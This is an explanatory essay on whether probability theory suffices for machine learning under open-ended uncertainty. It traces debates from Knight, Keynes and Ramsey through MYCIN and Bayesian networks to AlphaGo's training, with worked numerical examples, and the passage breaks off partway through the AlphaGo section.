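# Can machine learning handle real-world uncertainty, or does it need a new theory of probability?

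## What the question asks

In machine learning, a program acquires a skill from examples or practice instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Most machine learning systems express what they have learned as probabilities, and how well that works depends a good deal on the task. A program that plays the board game Go has a complete list of the legal moves, can compute the position that follows each one, and can replay the game without limit. AlphaGo, built by the company DeepMind, beat one of the world's strongest players in 2016 after much practice of this kind. A delivery robot on a city pavement has a list of the objects its designers thought of, but it will eventually meet something that is not on the list. The designers cannot find out what that will be by replaying events on the street a million times beforehand.

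Some researchers conclude from this contrast that open-ended uncertainty needs new mathematics. Others expect present methods to be enough, given more data, more computing power and better engineering. The two groups can easily misunderstand each other, because "uncertainty" covers several conditions and "a new theory of probability" could mean either a replacement for the axioms or just some theorems that nobody has proved yet.

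### Risk and uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight reserved "risk" for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics. He used "uncertainty" for cases in which nobody can form such a group because the situation is too close to unique. His example is a manufacturer deciding whether to expand his factory. The manufacturer can make an estimate and, Knight insisted, also estimates how far to trust it, but there are too few similar cases to tabulate.

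A commuter's bus illustrates the difference between risk and Knightian uncertainty. Suppose the bus was more than five minutes late on 30 of 250 mornings over the past year. The chance that it will be that late tomorrow is about 12%, and this is risk as long as the service stays the same. The commuter faces Knightian uncertainty about what will have replaced the route in fifteen years, because there are no similar cases to count and the replacement may be something nobody has proposed yet.

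Uncertainty about the same bus can come from two sources. Traffic and the number of passengers at each stop vary from morning to morning, and that variation remains however long the commuter keeps records. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the process itself. A newcomer who has caught the bus four times also faces epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the predictor's lack of knowledge. Four rides are too few to reliably distinguish a 5% rate of lateness from a 30% one, but more rides reduce this uncertainty. In Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn’t Exist*, the statistician David Spiegelhalter uses a coin to show how the first kind can become the second. Before he flips it, his listeners' answer of "50–50" concerns chance. After he has flipped the coin, looked at it and covered it, no randomness is left, and most people still answer "50–50", but only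 because they don't know the result.

Knight's distinction between measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty is less sharp than its reputation suggests. He allowed for every gradation between a uniform group of insured lives and a wholly unique judgment. He also conceded that the distinction doesn't affect how people act when only a single instance is at stake, because they put a rough probability on their own opinion and act on it. People who think ordinary probability is enough can cite this concession.

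The idea is also ambiguous, because a person may know all the outcomes but not their odds, or may not know all the outcomes. Knight's definition concerns the odds, though he added, almost as an afterthought, a factor for events "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgment. In *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2019) observes that Knight never explicitly discusses an unknown list of outcomes, while Townsend and colleagues (2024) read his "true" uncertainty as a question about what is possible at all. From here on, Knightian uncertainty covers both conditions and means uncertainty to which nobody can give a well-founded probability, often because nobody has thought of some of the outcomes. Missing odds and missing outcomes still pose very different mathematical problems.

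### The axioms, and what Bayes' rule can do with them

The mathematics in question dates in its standard form from 1933, when the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov published in German the book that became, in English, *Foundations of the Theory of Probability* (1950). It begins with a set of all the possible outcomes, for which modern texts write Ω. An event is a subset of Ω: for a die, Ω = {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6} and "even" is {2, 4, 6}. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives the axioms in their usual modern form:

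1. No event has a negative probability: P(A) ≥ 0.
2. Something in the set must happen: P(Ω) = 1.
3. If two events cannot happen together, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities: P(A ∪ B) = P(A) + P(B) whenever A ∩ B = ∅.

Kolmogorov's own list is longer because it includes two conditions on which subsets count as events and a further axiom for infinite collections. The axioms do little to determine which probabilities a person should start with. For a die, they allow equal chances for all six faces, but they also allow a 90% chance of a six.

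What the axioms do fix is how the numbers must change with evidence. Write P(E | H) for the probability of evidence E if hypothesis H is true. Bayes' rule follows in two lines from the definition of conditional probability:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

The denominator P(E) is the sum of P(H) × P(E | H) over all the hypotheses. Suppose the delivery robot's camera picks up a shape ahead, and its designers have allowed for three possibilities. The table uses invented numbers to show how each of two alternative observations would update the same starting beliefs.

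| Object | Belief before | Chance that it moves sideways | Belief after it does | Chance that it rises into the air | Belief after it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardboard box | 60% | 10% | 15% | 0.1% | 92% |
| Dog | 30% | 80% | 62% | 0.01% | 5% |
| Child | 10% | 90% | 23% | 0.02% | 3% |

If the object moves sideways, the probability that it is a dog is 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24, divided by 0.06 + 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.39, which gives 62%. As it should, the movement makes a box less likely and the living things more likely.

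Suppose the shape then rises into the air because it is a loose party balloon. Every hypothesis on the list makes this very improbable, and the total in the denominator is only 0.00065. Dividing by that total still makes the three beliefs add up to 100%, and the robot ends up 92% sure that it is looking at a box. The balloon was not on the list, so its prior probability was zero, and multiplying zero by any likelihood gives zero. Bayes' rule redistributes belief among the listed hypotheses and cannot add one. This limit is part of Kolmogorov's construction, in which Ω holds "all the variants which we regard a priori as possible" and the hypotheses in Bayes' theorem must together make up the whole of Ω.

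The robot's designers have two obvious remedies. They could raise an alarm when the denominator drops very low, which is sensible but not part of the rule itself. Or they could add a hypothesis called "something else", with a prior of, say, 5%. They would then have to specify the chance that "something else" would rise into the air. If they chose 1%, the robot would assign a 45% probability to the object being something unlisted, but if they chose 0.01%, that probability would be under 1%. Nobody can say which choice is right without knowing what "something else" consists of.

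### Learning from examples

In practice, a robot of this kind would get its numbers from a trained model rather than from a table that someone typed in. A model is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers. To train it, the designers show it a photograph with a known label, such as "dog", and the model returns a probability for each possible label. A loss function measures how far that answer is from the correct one and gives the result as a single number, the loss. The computer works out how a slight change in each adjustable number would alter the loss, shifts them all a little in the direction that lowers it, and moves on to the next photograph. After millions of these steps, the designers test the model on photographs they held back from training.

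Researchers usually justify using test results to predict future performance by assuming that the training examples, the test examples and all future cases come independently from the same probability distribution. This assumption is called "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed. If it holds, 50 mistakes on 1,000 photographs held back from training mean a future error rate of about 5%, give or take a percentage point or so. Independence matters as much as having the same distribution, because a thousand frames from one video of one dog contain far less information than photographs of a thousand different dogs.

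The assumption is a judgment about the world that no theorem establishes. Kolmogorov wrote that one of the most important problems in the philosophy of the natural sciences is to specify precisely when real events may be treated as independent, and he left it open. Knight had noted the other half of the difficulty in 1921, when he wrote that confidence that past proportions will hold in the future rests on a prior judgment, which no amount of counting provides.

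A study can rest on false assumptions and still reach a sound conclusion. Spiegelhalter's article describes a trial of the steroid dexamethasone on more than 6,000 patients in hospital with COVID-19. The standard analysis assumes that patients are independent and, within each group, equally likely to survive. Neither assumption was true. Patients in the same hospital, for example, share staff and routines. But the effect was so strong that a more careful model would have led to the same conclusion, and the finding changed medical practice. If the result had been marginal, the assumptions would have needed much closer checking.

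Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it meets in use. Sometimes only the proportions change. For example, a model might misread 2% of photographs taken in daytime and 20% of those taken at night. If 90% of its training photographs were taken in daytime, its error rate on them is 3.8%. In a northern December, when half the deliveries are after dark, the error rate rises to 11%, even though the model hasn't changed. The engineers can correct for this if they know the new proportions. The balloon is harder, because the training data contain no photographs of one to reweight.

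### Keeping score

To judge whether a system handles uncertainty, we have to check its probabilities, and a single outcome is hardly enough to do that. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry, she was not necessarily wrong. Spiegelhalter points out that no instrument can measure the true probability of rain to compare with hers. But we can take all the days when she gave a 70% chance and check whether it rained on about 70% of them. This agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies is called calibration.

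However, a forecaster can easily be calibrated without being informative. Suppose it rains on 40 days out of 100. A forecaster who announces a 40% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't distinguish the days when rain is likely from the days when it isn't. A second forecaster announces 70% on 50 of the days, and it rains on 35 of them. He announces 10% on the other 50, and it rains on 5. He is also perfectly calibrated, and his forecasts are far more useful to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

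The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, distinguishes the two forecasters. It takes the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 for rain and 0 for no rain, squares it, and averages over all the forecasts. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it does not, and lower is better. Over the hundred days, the first forecaster scores 0.24 and her rival 0.15. A forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability she really holds.

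Some tasks require choices more than forecasts, and the usual measure for these is regret, which is how much worse a learner did than the best fixed choice in hindsight. Suppose the robot has two routes to the same customer, and over ten days it switches between them and travels for 185 minutes in total. If the canal path would have taken 170 minutes in all and the high street 200, its regret is 15 minutes. The calculation doesn't require the days to resemble one another or to come from any distribution, so regret appeals to people who distrust the i.i.d. assumption. However, the best fixed choice can be a low standard. If floods close the canal path and roadworks close the high street, the robot can deliver every parcel late and still have zero regret.

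### Small worlds

The balloon problem has a well-known precedent in decision theory. In *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), the statistician Leonard Savage set out rules for choosing under uncertainty with personal probabilities. A decision has three parts. A state describes the world and leaves nothing relevant out, a consequence is anything that may happen to the person, and an act assigns a consequence to each state. In his example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, perhaps rotten, beside it. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. Because the egg is either good or rotten, these three acts have six consequences, ranging from a six-egg omelet to five good eggs ruined.

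Savage considered a cook who does not know whether one bad egg spoils an omelet. He listed four states instead of two, to cover both whether the egg is bad and whether a bad egg would spoil the omelet. He thought this solution worked in general, and it does when somebody has thought to ask the relevant question.

Savage illustrated the limits of the method with two proverbs. "Look before you leap", taken to its extreme, would require a person to consider every possible state of the world and choose one plan now for the rest of their life. He called this "utterly ridiculous", and wrote that people cannot follow the principle even to plan a picnic or play a game of chess. "You can cross that bridge when you come to it" stood for the practical alternative of artificially confining attention to a world small enough to look before leaping. He admitted that he could not formulate criteria for choosing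 the small world, and suspected that the choice came down to judgment and experience.

Later writers use the second proverb differently. The game theorist Ken Binmore, in *Making decisions in large worlds*, says that people are in a small world if they can always look before they leap, and in a large one if there are bridges they cannot cross before they come to them. In this sense, which is now common, a small world is a decision problem whose states, acts and consequences someone can list beforehand.

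Savage's two examples, chess and a picnic, fail for different reasons, and the difference matters for Go and the robot. Chess has fixed rules, so its possible games could in principle be listed, but Gigerenzer puts their number at about 10<sup>120</sup>, more than the estimated number of atoms in the universe, and no machine can go through them all. Nobody can list everything that might happen at a picnic, even in principle. Go is like chess, so more computing power and better approximation are at least the right kind of remedy for it. The two camps disagree about whether they would help with the picnic at all.

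### Three readings of the claim

The claim that machines need a breakthrough in probability theory before they can handle the real world has at least three readings, and each would need different evidence.

On the "new axioms" reading, ordinary probability must be replaced by something else or become a special case of it. Cuzzolin (2021) argues for this in *Uncertainty measures* with the example of a player facing ten doors, each leading to a roulette wheel with different odds. On this view, no single distribution properly expresses the player's ignorance about which game he is about to play. Alternatives have existed for decades, including credal sets, which use a set of probability distributions instead of one. A Bayesian would reply that the possible doors are known, so the player can assign each a probability of one tenth. The existence of a more general formalism therefore does little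 to show that machine learning needs one. Showing that would take either a task on which a system built on the more general axioms reliably beats the best system built on the ordinary ones, with the same data and computing power, or a proof that every ordinary system must fail at something that matters in practice.

The "new results within the axioms" reading keeps Kolmogorov's framework but holds that it lacks needed theorems or workable algorithms. A good precedent is a 1931 result that Spiegelhalter recounts. The Italian actuary Bruno de Finetti proved that if a person's probability for a sequence of events does not depend on their order, that person should act as if the events were independent with some fixed but unknown chance. The theorem replaced a claim about the world with a judgment that people can examine. Comparable evidence today would be a guarantee for predictions under distribution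 shift that rests on conditions an engineer can check, or a practical algorithm for a calculation that can currently be done only in theory. A proof that no such guarantee is possible without extra assumptions would also count, because researchers would then know which assumptions to look for.

On the remaining reading, "no new theory", data, computing power and engineering are enough. It gains support if errors and Brier scores on unfamiliar cases keep falling as systems grow, while the underlying probability theory stays the same. A plateau on unfamiliar cases, with continued improvement on familiar ones, would weaken it. Gigerenzer doesn't fit neatly into any of the three readings. He wants simple rules of thumb for large worlds and a theory of when each one works, but he doesn't ask for new axioms of probability. The "no new theory" reading is probably the easiest to test, but a benchmark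 of surprises can include only those its builders thought of and listed in advance.

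## The first disputes over probability, from economics to early AI, 1921 to 1990

In 1921, the year of Knight's book, the economist John Maynard Keynes raised a different objection to putting a number on every uncertainty. He argued in *A Treatise on Probability* that a probability is a logical relation between evidence and a conclusion, and that many of these relations have no numerical value. If the barometer is high but the clouds are black, he thought, a walker may have no rational basis for judging rain more likely than not, less likely than not, or as likely as not. He took the same view in a 1937 article, writing "We simply do not know" about the prospect of a European war and the price of copper in twenty years' time.

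The best-known reply came from Frank Ramsey, a young Cambridge mathematician and philosopher who had attended Keynes's economics lectures. He first objected in a 1922 review, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey*. In *Truth and Probability*, Ramsey (1926) wrote that he could not perceive the logical relations Keynes described. He suspected that nobody else could either, because people agree so little about them. He argued that people accept the general laws of probability, yet no one can say what probability "this is red" gives to "that is blue". He compared this to everyone knowing the laws of geometry but nobody being able to tell whether an object was round or square.

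Ramsey proposed to measure a belief by how far a person would act on it. He imagined himself at a crossroads, fairly sure of the way, but able to cross the fields to ask someone. Suppose the wrong road would delay him by an hour, and he would accept a detour of at most 15 minutes to ask. A certain delay of 15 minutes is then as bad to him as the chance of a 60-minute delay, so his degree of belief that he is on the right road is 1 − 15/60, or 75%.

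Ramsey answered Keynes directly. He thought some beliefs were easier to measure than others, but saw no sharp line between those that have a number and those that don't. He claimed little precision for his theory, and compared working it out in full detail to calculating seven decimal places of a result valid only to two.

### The Dutch book

Ramsey measured people's beliefs by how they would act on them, and this gave him a reason for the laws of probability. Someone who broke those laws, he wrote, "could have a book made against him by a cunning better" and would lose no matter what happened. Bruno de Finetti reached the same idea independently and worked it into a proof in the 1930s. The idea is now called the Dutch book argument.

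Suppose a man gives a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.6 to no rain, and uses these numbers as his betting prices. He will pay £0.60 for a ticket that returns £1 if it rains, and £0.60 for one that returns £1 if it doesn't. The tickets cost him £1.20 and together return £1, so he loses £0.20 whatever the weather. If both prices were £0.40, a bookmaker would buy both tickets from him for £0.80 and collect £1, so he would again lose £0.20. He avoids a certain loss only if his two prices add up to £1.

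The addition rule for events that cannot happen together follows in the same way. Suppose the man prices "the bus is late" at £0.30, "the bus is cancelled" at £0.20, and "late or cancelled" at £0.40. The bookmaker sells him the first two tickets for £0.50 and buys the combined one from him for £0.40. If the bus is late or cancelled, he collects £1 on one ticket and pays out £1 on another. If it runs on time, no ticket pays out. He loses 10 pence either way. Conversely, if his prices obey the axioms, every bet at those prices has an expected profit of zero by his own probabilities, so no combination of them can lose money in every outcome.

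The argument's most important assumption is that the man must quote a single price for every ticket and buy or sell at that price. Real people can decline to do so. A cautious man might pay up to £0.40 for the rain ticket and refuse to sell one for less than £0.60. Nobody can make a book against him on that ticket, and his behaviour doesn't reveal a single probability between the two prices. Ramsey answered that we are betting all our lives, because whenever we go to the station we are betting that a train will run. But going to the station shows only that a person's confidence in the train is above some threshold. The example shows that people can't avoid acting under uncertainty, but it doesn't show that they have an exact price for everything.

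Ramsey himself recognised other difficulties with using bets to measure belief. An extra pound is worth less to a rich man than to a poor one, some people enjoy gambling, and the offer of a bet may change the opinion it was meant to measure. He therefore stated his theory in units of value instead of money. He also noticed that people may not keep to their conditional odds after learning something new, a problem that matters for any machine that learns. His rule for conditional bets, which are called off unless some condition q is true, fixes a person's odds on p given q today, but learning q might alter that person's whole system of beliefs. Ramsey thought the person ought to keep the same odds after learning q, but showing that inconsistent odds today can lead to a sure loss does not prove it.

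The argument concerns consistency, not accuracy. If a forecaster gives rain a 99% chance every morning in a desert, a bookmaker cannot guarantee a profit from her bets as long as she gives dry weather 1%. Ramsey accepted this, writing that a person's original expectations may be anything he likes within the limits of consistency.

### Cox's theorem and Friedman's denial

In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox derived the same laws without using bets. Horvitz, Heckerman and Langlotz (1986), in *A Framework for Comparing Alternative Formalisms for Plausible Reasoning*, restated his assumptions for AI researchers as seven properties. These require, among other things, that a single real number represents the degree of belief in any well-defined proposition, that logically equivalent propositions get equal belief, and that belief in "not Q" falls as belief in Q rises. They also require that belief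 in "Q and R" depends only on the belief in Q and the belief in R given Q.

The derivation begins with three propositions joined by "and". A person can combine the first two and then add the third, or combine the last two and then add the first. These are the same proposition, so the results must agree:

F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z))

If F is continuous and increasing, the belief numbers can be rescaled so that F is multiplication. This gives the product rule, from which Bayes' rule follows. A similar argument about "not" shows that the rescaled beliefs in Q and in "not Q" add up to 1. Any system that satisfies all the properties is therefore ordinary probability, perhaps on an unfamiliar scale. However, the proof needs a continuous range of beliefs, and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern showed in 1999 that the result can fail when there are only finitely many propositions.

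Keynes would have rejected Cox's first assumption, because he denied that every belief has a number. Horvitz and colleagues thought the theorem was useful partly because it lets critics of probability say which property they reject. Dempster–Shafer theory, for example, gives each proposition two numbers and drops the requirement that every well-defined proposition has a degree of belief. Cox's theorem and the Dutch book argument share a weakness. They show that if one number must represent each belief, the numbers should obey the laws of probability, but not that one number is enough.

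The view that one number is enough to describe uncertainty about an event became very influential in economics. In his textbook *Price Theory* (1976), Milton Friedman wrote that he had not used Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty because he did not believe it was valid. He followed Savage, who had derived personal probabilities from consistent choices, and held that we may treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event.

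Friedman was right that a manufacturer who builds a factory has acted as if its chances were good enough. But a probability inferred from his choice doesn't show how much evidence he had for it, which was Knight's question. Daniel Ellsberg had also argued in 1961, using bets on urns, that reasonable people do not always choose as if they had assigned probabilities to events. Friedman's phrase "every conceivable event" also leaves out events nobody has conceived of. He was claiming more for the theory than his source, Savage, who had confined it to small worlds.

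### Early AI looks for something else

McCarthy and Hayes were the first AI researchers to face the problem. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), they wanted a program that would represent its knowledge as sentences of formal logic and then prove that a plan would reach its goal. They considered attaching a probability to each sentence but raised two practical objections.

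McCarthy and Hayes had two objections to attaching probabilities to sentences. One was that nobody knew how to do this for sentences with words like "all" and "some" in a way that matched people's convictions. A single penguin makes "all birds fly" false, yet people rely on something close to it. The other objection was that the information needed to assign the numbers "is not ordinarily available", so a formalism that required these numbers could not express the facts people have. They agreed, however, that their formalism would eventually have to allow statements about the probabilities of events.

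The arithmetic supports their objection about missing information. Ten yes-or-no variables have 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible combinations, and since the probabilities must add up to 1, a full table needs 1,023 separate numbers. Thirty variables need more than a billion. No expert could supply that many probabilities, and no hospital has enough patients to estimate them by counting.

In the same paper, McCarthy and Hayes separately treated a harder problem. They wanted their program to conclude that if one person looks up another's number and dials it, the two will be in conversation. But someone may have torn out the page or inked over the number, the caller may be blind, the telephone system may be out of order, or the other person may suddenly have been taken ill. They could add a condition to rule out each exception, but they could also keep thinking of more. They tentatively proposed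 an operator meaning "normally", which would let the program draw the usual conclusion unless it had information to the contrary, but they warned that the idea might prove useless.

The most successful early alternative to probability came from medicine. Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan developed certainty factors in the mid-1970s for MYCIN, an expert system for diagnosing and treating meningitis and blood infections. An expert system applies if-then rules that its builders obtained from human specialists. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* recounts that the MYCIN team started with Bayes' rule but gradually rejected a purely probabilistic reading of the numbers. According to David Heckerman's *The Certainty-Factor Model*, their method became the standard way to handle uncertainty in rule-based systems.

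A certainty factor runs from −1, for evidence that disproves a hypothesis, to +1, for evidence that proves it. One MYCIN rule gave a factor of 0.7 to *Streptococcus* if the organism was gram-positive, was round and grew in chains. If two rules with positive factors x and y support the same hypothesis, MYCIN combines them as follows:

combined factor = x + y − xy

Factors of 0.7 and 0.4 give a result of 0.82. The method is attractive because a programmer can add a rule without checking how its evidence relates to the evidence in all the other rules.

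That convenience is also the method's main defect. Suppose a laboratory report gives a factor of 0.7, and a doctor's note that copies the report gives another 0.7. MYCIN's formula raises the total to 0.91, and a second copy raises it to 0.97, which is close to certainty, even though neither copy adds any information about the patient.

*Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) traced the trouble to an inconsistency between the original definition of a certainty factor and the functions MYCIN used to combine these factors. The functions do have probabilistic interpretations, but under them a certainty factor is a rescaled likelihood ratio. A likelihood ratio is the chance of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its chance if the hypothesis is false. For favourable evidence with a likelihood ratio L, one such scale is 1 − 1/L, so a factor of 0.7 corresponds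 to a ratio of about 3.3. Multiplying the ratios for two such factors gives about 11, which corresponds to a factor of 0.91, exactly what MYCIN's formula gives when it combines them.

So MYCIN was multiplying likelihood ratios, as Bayes' rule does when pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the hypothesis is true. This independence is one of the strongest of the unrealistic assumptions that MYCIN's builders had wanted to avoid by not using probability. Their method still relied on it, but in a form that was hard to see.

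### The 1985 argument

Researchers who favoured probability felt that the rest of AI was not giving them a fair hearing, and in 1985 they held the first conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. Parsons recalls in *Uncertainty in artificial intelligence* that most of the field thought probabilistic methods needed too much computation and data for realistic applications.

*In Defense of Probability* (Cheeseman, 1985) argued that certainty factors, fuzzy logic, Dempster–Shafer theory and the other new schemes were unnecessary because "probability is all that is needed". Cheeseman thought their inventors had mistaken probability for a frequency. A doctor who treats probability as a frequency needs a count of earlier patients with exactly the same symptoms, which she usually won't have. If she treats it as a measure of belief given the evidence, she can combine whatever she knows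 and fill the gaps with assumptions, most commonly that pieces of evidence are independent given the diagnosis.

Cheeseman's answer to the MYCIN team is his most convincing passage. Their expert had agreed that the three observations made *Streptococcus* 70% likely, but he balked at the conclusion that they made its absence 30% likely, which seemed to treat the same evidence as both for and against the infection. Cheeseman replied that the team had ignored the probability of infection before the tests and so misrepresented the situation to the expert, whose unease was no surprise. If that probability was 1%, the evidence raised it to 70% and lowered the probability of absence from 99% to 30%, so both changes favor the infection and there is no paradox.

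He also addressed the objection that a single number cannot distinguish a well-founded probability from a guess. Before a black box starts printing decimal digits, an observer gives the first digit a 10% chance of being a 7. After 10,000 digits, with each of the ten appearing 1,000 times in no noticeable order, she gives the next digit the same chance, but she no longer expects further digits to change her estimate much. Probability theory can represent this difference with a distribution over the unknown frequency of 7s, whose standard deviation has fallen to about 0.003. This is a good Bayesian reply to Knight when only the odds are unknown. The example does not cover cases where the possible outcomes are also unknown, because the observer knew from the start that the box would print one of ten digits.

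Cheeseman acknowledged that probabilities can be arbitrary without an agreed list of possibilities. Given five unexplained "concepts", a to e, the rule of equal ignorance assigns each a probability of one fifth. If someone then reveals that a is really either f or g, there are six concepts, each with a probability of one sixth. The total for the old a rises from 20% to 33% only because someone relabelled it. Cheeseman replied that the concepts were meaningless, and that the arbitrariness disappears once they correspond to real possibilities. He wrote that if a problem is undefined, neither probability nor any other theory can yield anything useful about it. This is a reasonable answer for a hospital with a catalogue of bacteria, but it mostly restates the difficulty for a designer who has to define the problem.

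Cheeseman's opponents had different concerns. Zadeh (1985), in *Is Probability Theory Sufficient for Dealing with Uncertainty in AI*, argued that it is not, using examples such as "it is very likely that Mary is young". His fuzzy logic allows a statement like "Mary is young" to be partly true. But "young" is vague even to someone who knows Mary's exact age, so the example concerns the meaning of words more than missing knowledge. Horvitz and colleagues reported the usual reply, that a vague statement can always be replaced by uncertainty about a precise one with similar content. The statistician Dennis Lindley took Cheeseman's side. Lindley (1987), in *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence*, issued the challenge that anything the alternatives could do, probability could do better. His worked examples support this claim against particular alternatives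 but can't establish it for all of them.

The practical objection remained. Under Cheeseman's default assumption of independence, a program would have counted the copied laboratory report twice, as MYCIN did, unless someone specified that one document was copied from the other. The program needed a compact way to record such connections and a fast way to calculate with them.

### Bayesian networks

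The computer scientist Judea Pearl supplied both, most influentially in his 1988 book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*. A Bayesian network is a diagram with a node for each variable and arrows between some of the nodes, arranged so that following the arrows never leads back to the starting node. The variables with arrows into a node are its parents. Each node has a small table that gives its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. Multiplying the matching entry from each table gives the probability of any complete set of values for the variables.

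Missing arrows reduce how many numbers the network needs. If ten yes-or-no variables have at most two parents each, each variable's table needs at most four numbers, one for each combination of the parents' values. The whole network therefore needs at most 40 numbers, compared with 1,023 for the full table. The other probabilities can be calculated from these numbers using the independence assumptions in the diagram.

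The copied report needs only three variables: whether the patient has *Streptococcus* (S), whether the laboratory reports chains (C), and whether the doctor's note mentions chains (N). The arrows run from S to C and from C to N. There is no arrow from S to N, because the doctor is only copying the report. The probability of any combination is then

P(S, C, N) = P(S) × P(C | S) × P(N | C)

Suppose 10% of such patients have *Streptococcus*. The laboratory reports chains for 90% of those who have it and 10% of those who don't. Because of copying errors, the note mentions chains in 98% of cases where the report does and 2% of cases where it doesn't. The network needs five numbers, while a full table would need seven. The table below compares the network's conclusions with those of a program that treats the report and the note as independent evidence about the patient.

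| What the program has | Belief in *Streptococcus*, from the network | Belief if the documents count as independent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither document | 10% | 10% |
| Laboratory report only | 50% | 50% |
| Doctor's note only | 46% | 46% |
| Both documents | 50% | 88% |

For the report alone, Bayes' rule gives (0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.09 / 0.18, which is 50%. Adding the note multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same 0.98, so the belief stays at 50%. On its own, the note is slightly weaker evidence than the report, because the doctor may have copied the report wrongly.

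Pearl also showed how to efficiently update a network that has no loops. Each node passes a short numerical summary to its neighbours, which combine it with their own tables and pass the result on. The amount of calculation grows roughly in proportion to the number of nodes, provided that none has too many parents. Networks with many interlocking loops are much harder to update. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact calculation in Bayesian networks is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method is fast in every case, even when the tables are small.

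Belief networks won over much of the field, including Shortliffe, who had helped to invent the older certainty-factor model. In a later review, *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, he and Heckerman concluded that networks overcame many of that model's limitations. Pearl received the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in 2011. Di Tomaso (2021), in *When Artificial Intelligence embraced uncertainty*, describes how unlikely this would have seemed in the 1970s, when probability was controversial in AI.

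### Who supplies the variables?

This episode is the best historical precedent for the "new results within the axioms" reading. In 1969, McCarthy and Hayes had good reason to think that probability was unusable for their purposes, but two decades later it was the leading method for expert systems. Kolmogorov's axioms had not changed, but a new representation had reduced the numbers required to what an expert could supply, and new algorithms had made many of the calculations feasible. Pearl later added a calculus of cause and effect, but the networks of 1988 need only ordinary probability. A researcher who concludes today that the axioms must be at fault, because the calculations are impractical or the data insufficient, is making an inference that has already failed once.

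However, the precedent covers only part of the problem. MYCIN's domain was close to a small world, since its builders could list the relevant organisms and tests. Pearl's networks made it much easier to state how variables depend on one another, but a person still had to choose the variables. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff had proposed considering every hypothesis that a computer program can express, but no computer can carry out the full calculation.

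A network can handle unlisted causes if they lead to a listed result at a steady rate. In McCarthy and Hayes's telephone example, a designer can include nodes for a broken line and a missing page, then allow a small probability that the call fails for some other reason. If the telephone company's records show that 3% of calls fail for unlisted reasons, that figure is well founded as long as the service stays the same. But the 3% doesn't help the caller decide whether to redial, walk to the house or call an ambulance, and there are no such records for a service that has just changed.

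Horvitz and colleagues divided reasoning under uncertainty into formulating the problem, assigning initial beliefs, and keeping those beliefs consistent as evidence arrives. Cox's theorem applies only to the last step. Formulating the problem, which includes listing the propositions that matter, had proved particularly difficult, and researchers were still debating whether an axiomatic theory of it was possible.

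## Go, 2016 to 2018, and what the solution depended on

The builders of expert systems had to decide which possibilities to list, but in Go the rules determine them. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

Go is hard for computers because it has so many possible games. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) estimates that a typical position has about 250 legal moves and a typical game lasts about 150 moves. That gives roughly 10<sup>360</sup> sequences, far more than in chess. Chess programs look some way ahead and score the resulting positions with a formula, but nobody had found a good enough formula for Go.

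*Learning to Play* (2026) divides Go programs into three generations. Programs with hand-coded rules, such as GNU Go, reached a medium amateur level. MoGo and Crazy Stone reached a strong amateur level by sampling, which means estimating how good a position is by playing many quick games from it to the end. AlphaGo combined sampling with neural networks and surpassed the best human players.

### Uncertainty in a game without chance

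In 2004, Thore Graepel, David MacKay and David Stern, researchers at Microsoft and the University of Cambridge, argued that probability has a role in Go even though the game has no dice or hidden cards. According to Ross, a writer at Microsoft Research, they reasoned that the tree of possible games is too big for any player to analyse, so the player is uncertain about where a move will lead.

They modelled this uncertainty with ordinary probabilities. They paired mid-game positions from 22,000 professional games with the final territories, and fitted a model that gave each point on the board a probability of ending up black or white. Adding these up gives an expected score. For example, if each of 20 points in a corner has an 80% chance of becoming black, the corner adds 16 − 4 = 12 points to Black's expected lead.

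Uncertainty about who is winning a Go game is an unusual kind of epistemic uncertainty, because the player has all the information and lacks only the time to work through it. The rules determine who would win from any position if both sides played perfectly, so someone who knew the rules and strictly obeyed the axioms of probability would have to give each side a probability of winning of either 0 or 1. Graepel's group avoided this problem by predicting how games between real players end, which can be checked against game records. AlphaGo's designers, whom Graepel later joined, did much the same.

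### How AlphaGo learned

Silver and colleagues trained a policy network, which gives a probability for each legal move, on 30 million positions from an online Go server. It correctly predicted the human expert's next move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system. They then had a copy of the network play against its own earlier versions, and adjusted it to make the moves from won games more likely. The adjusted copy beat the original in more than 80% of games.

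The AlphaGo team also trained a value network to estimate who would win from a given position. Their first attempt failed because the training examples were not independent. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same result, so the network memorised whole games. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. The team then generated 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play, and the two errors were almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234. The problem was easy to fix because generating new games of Go required only computing time.

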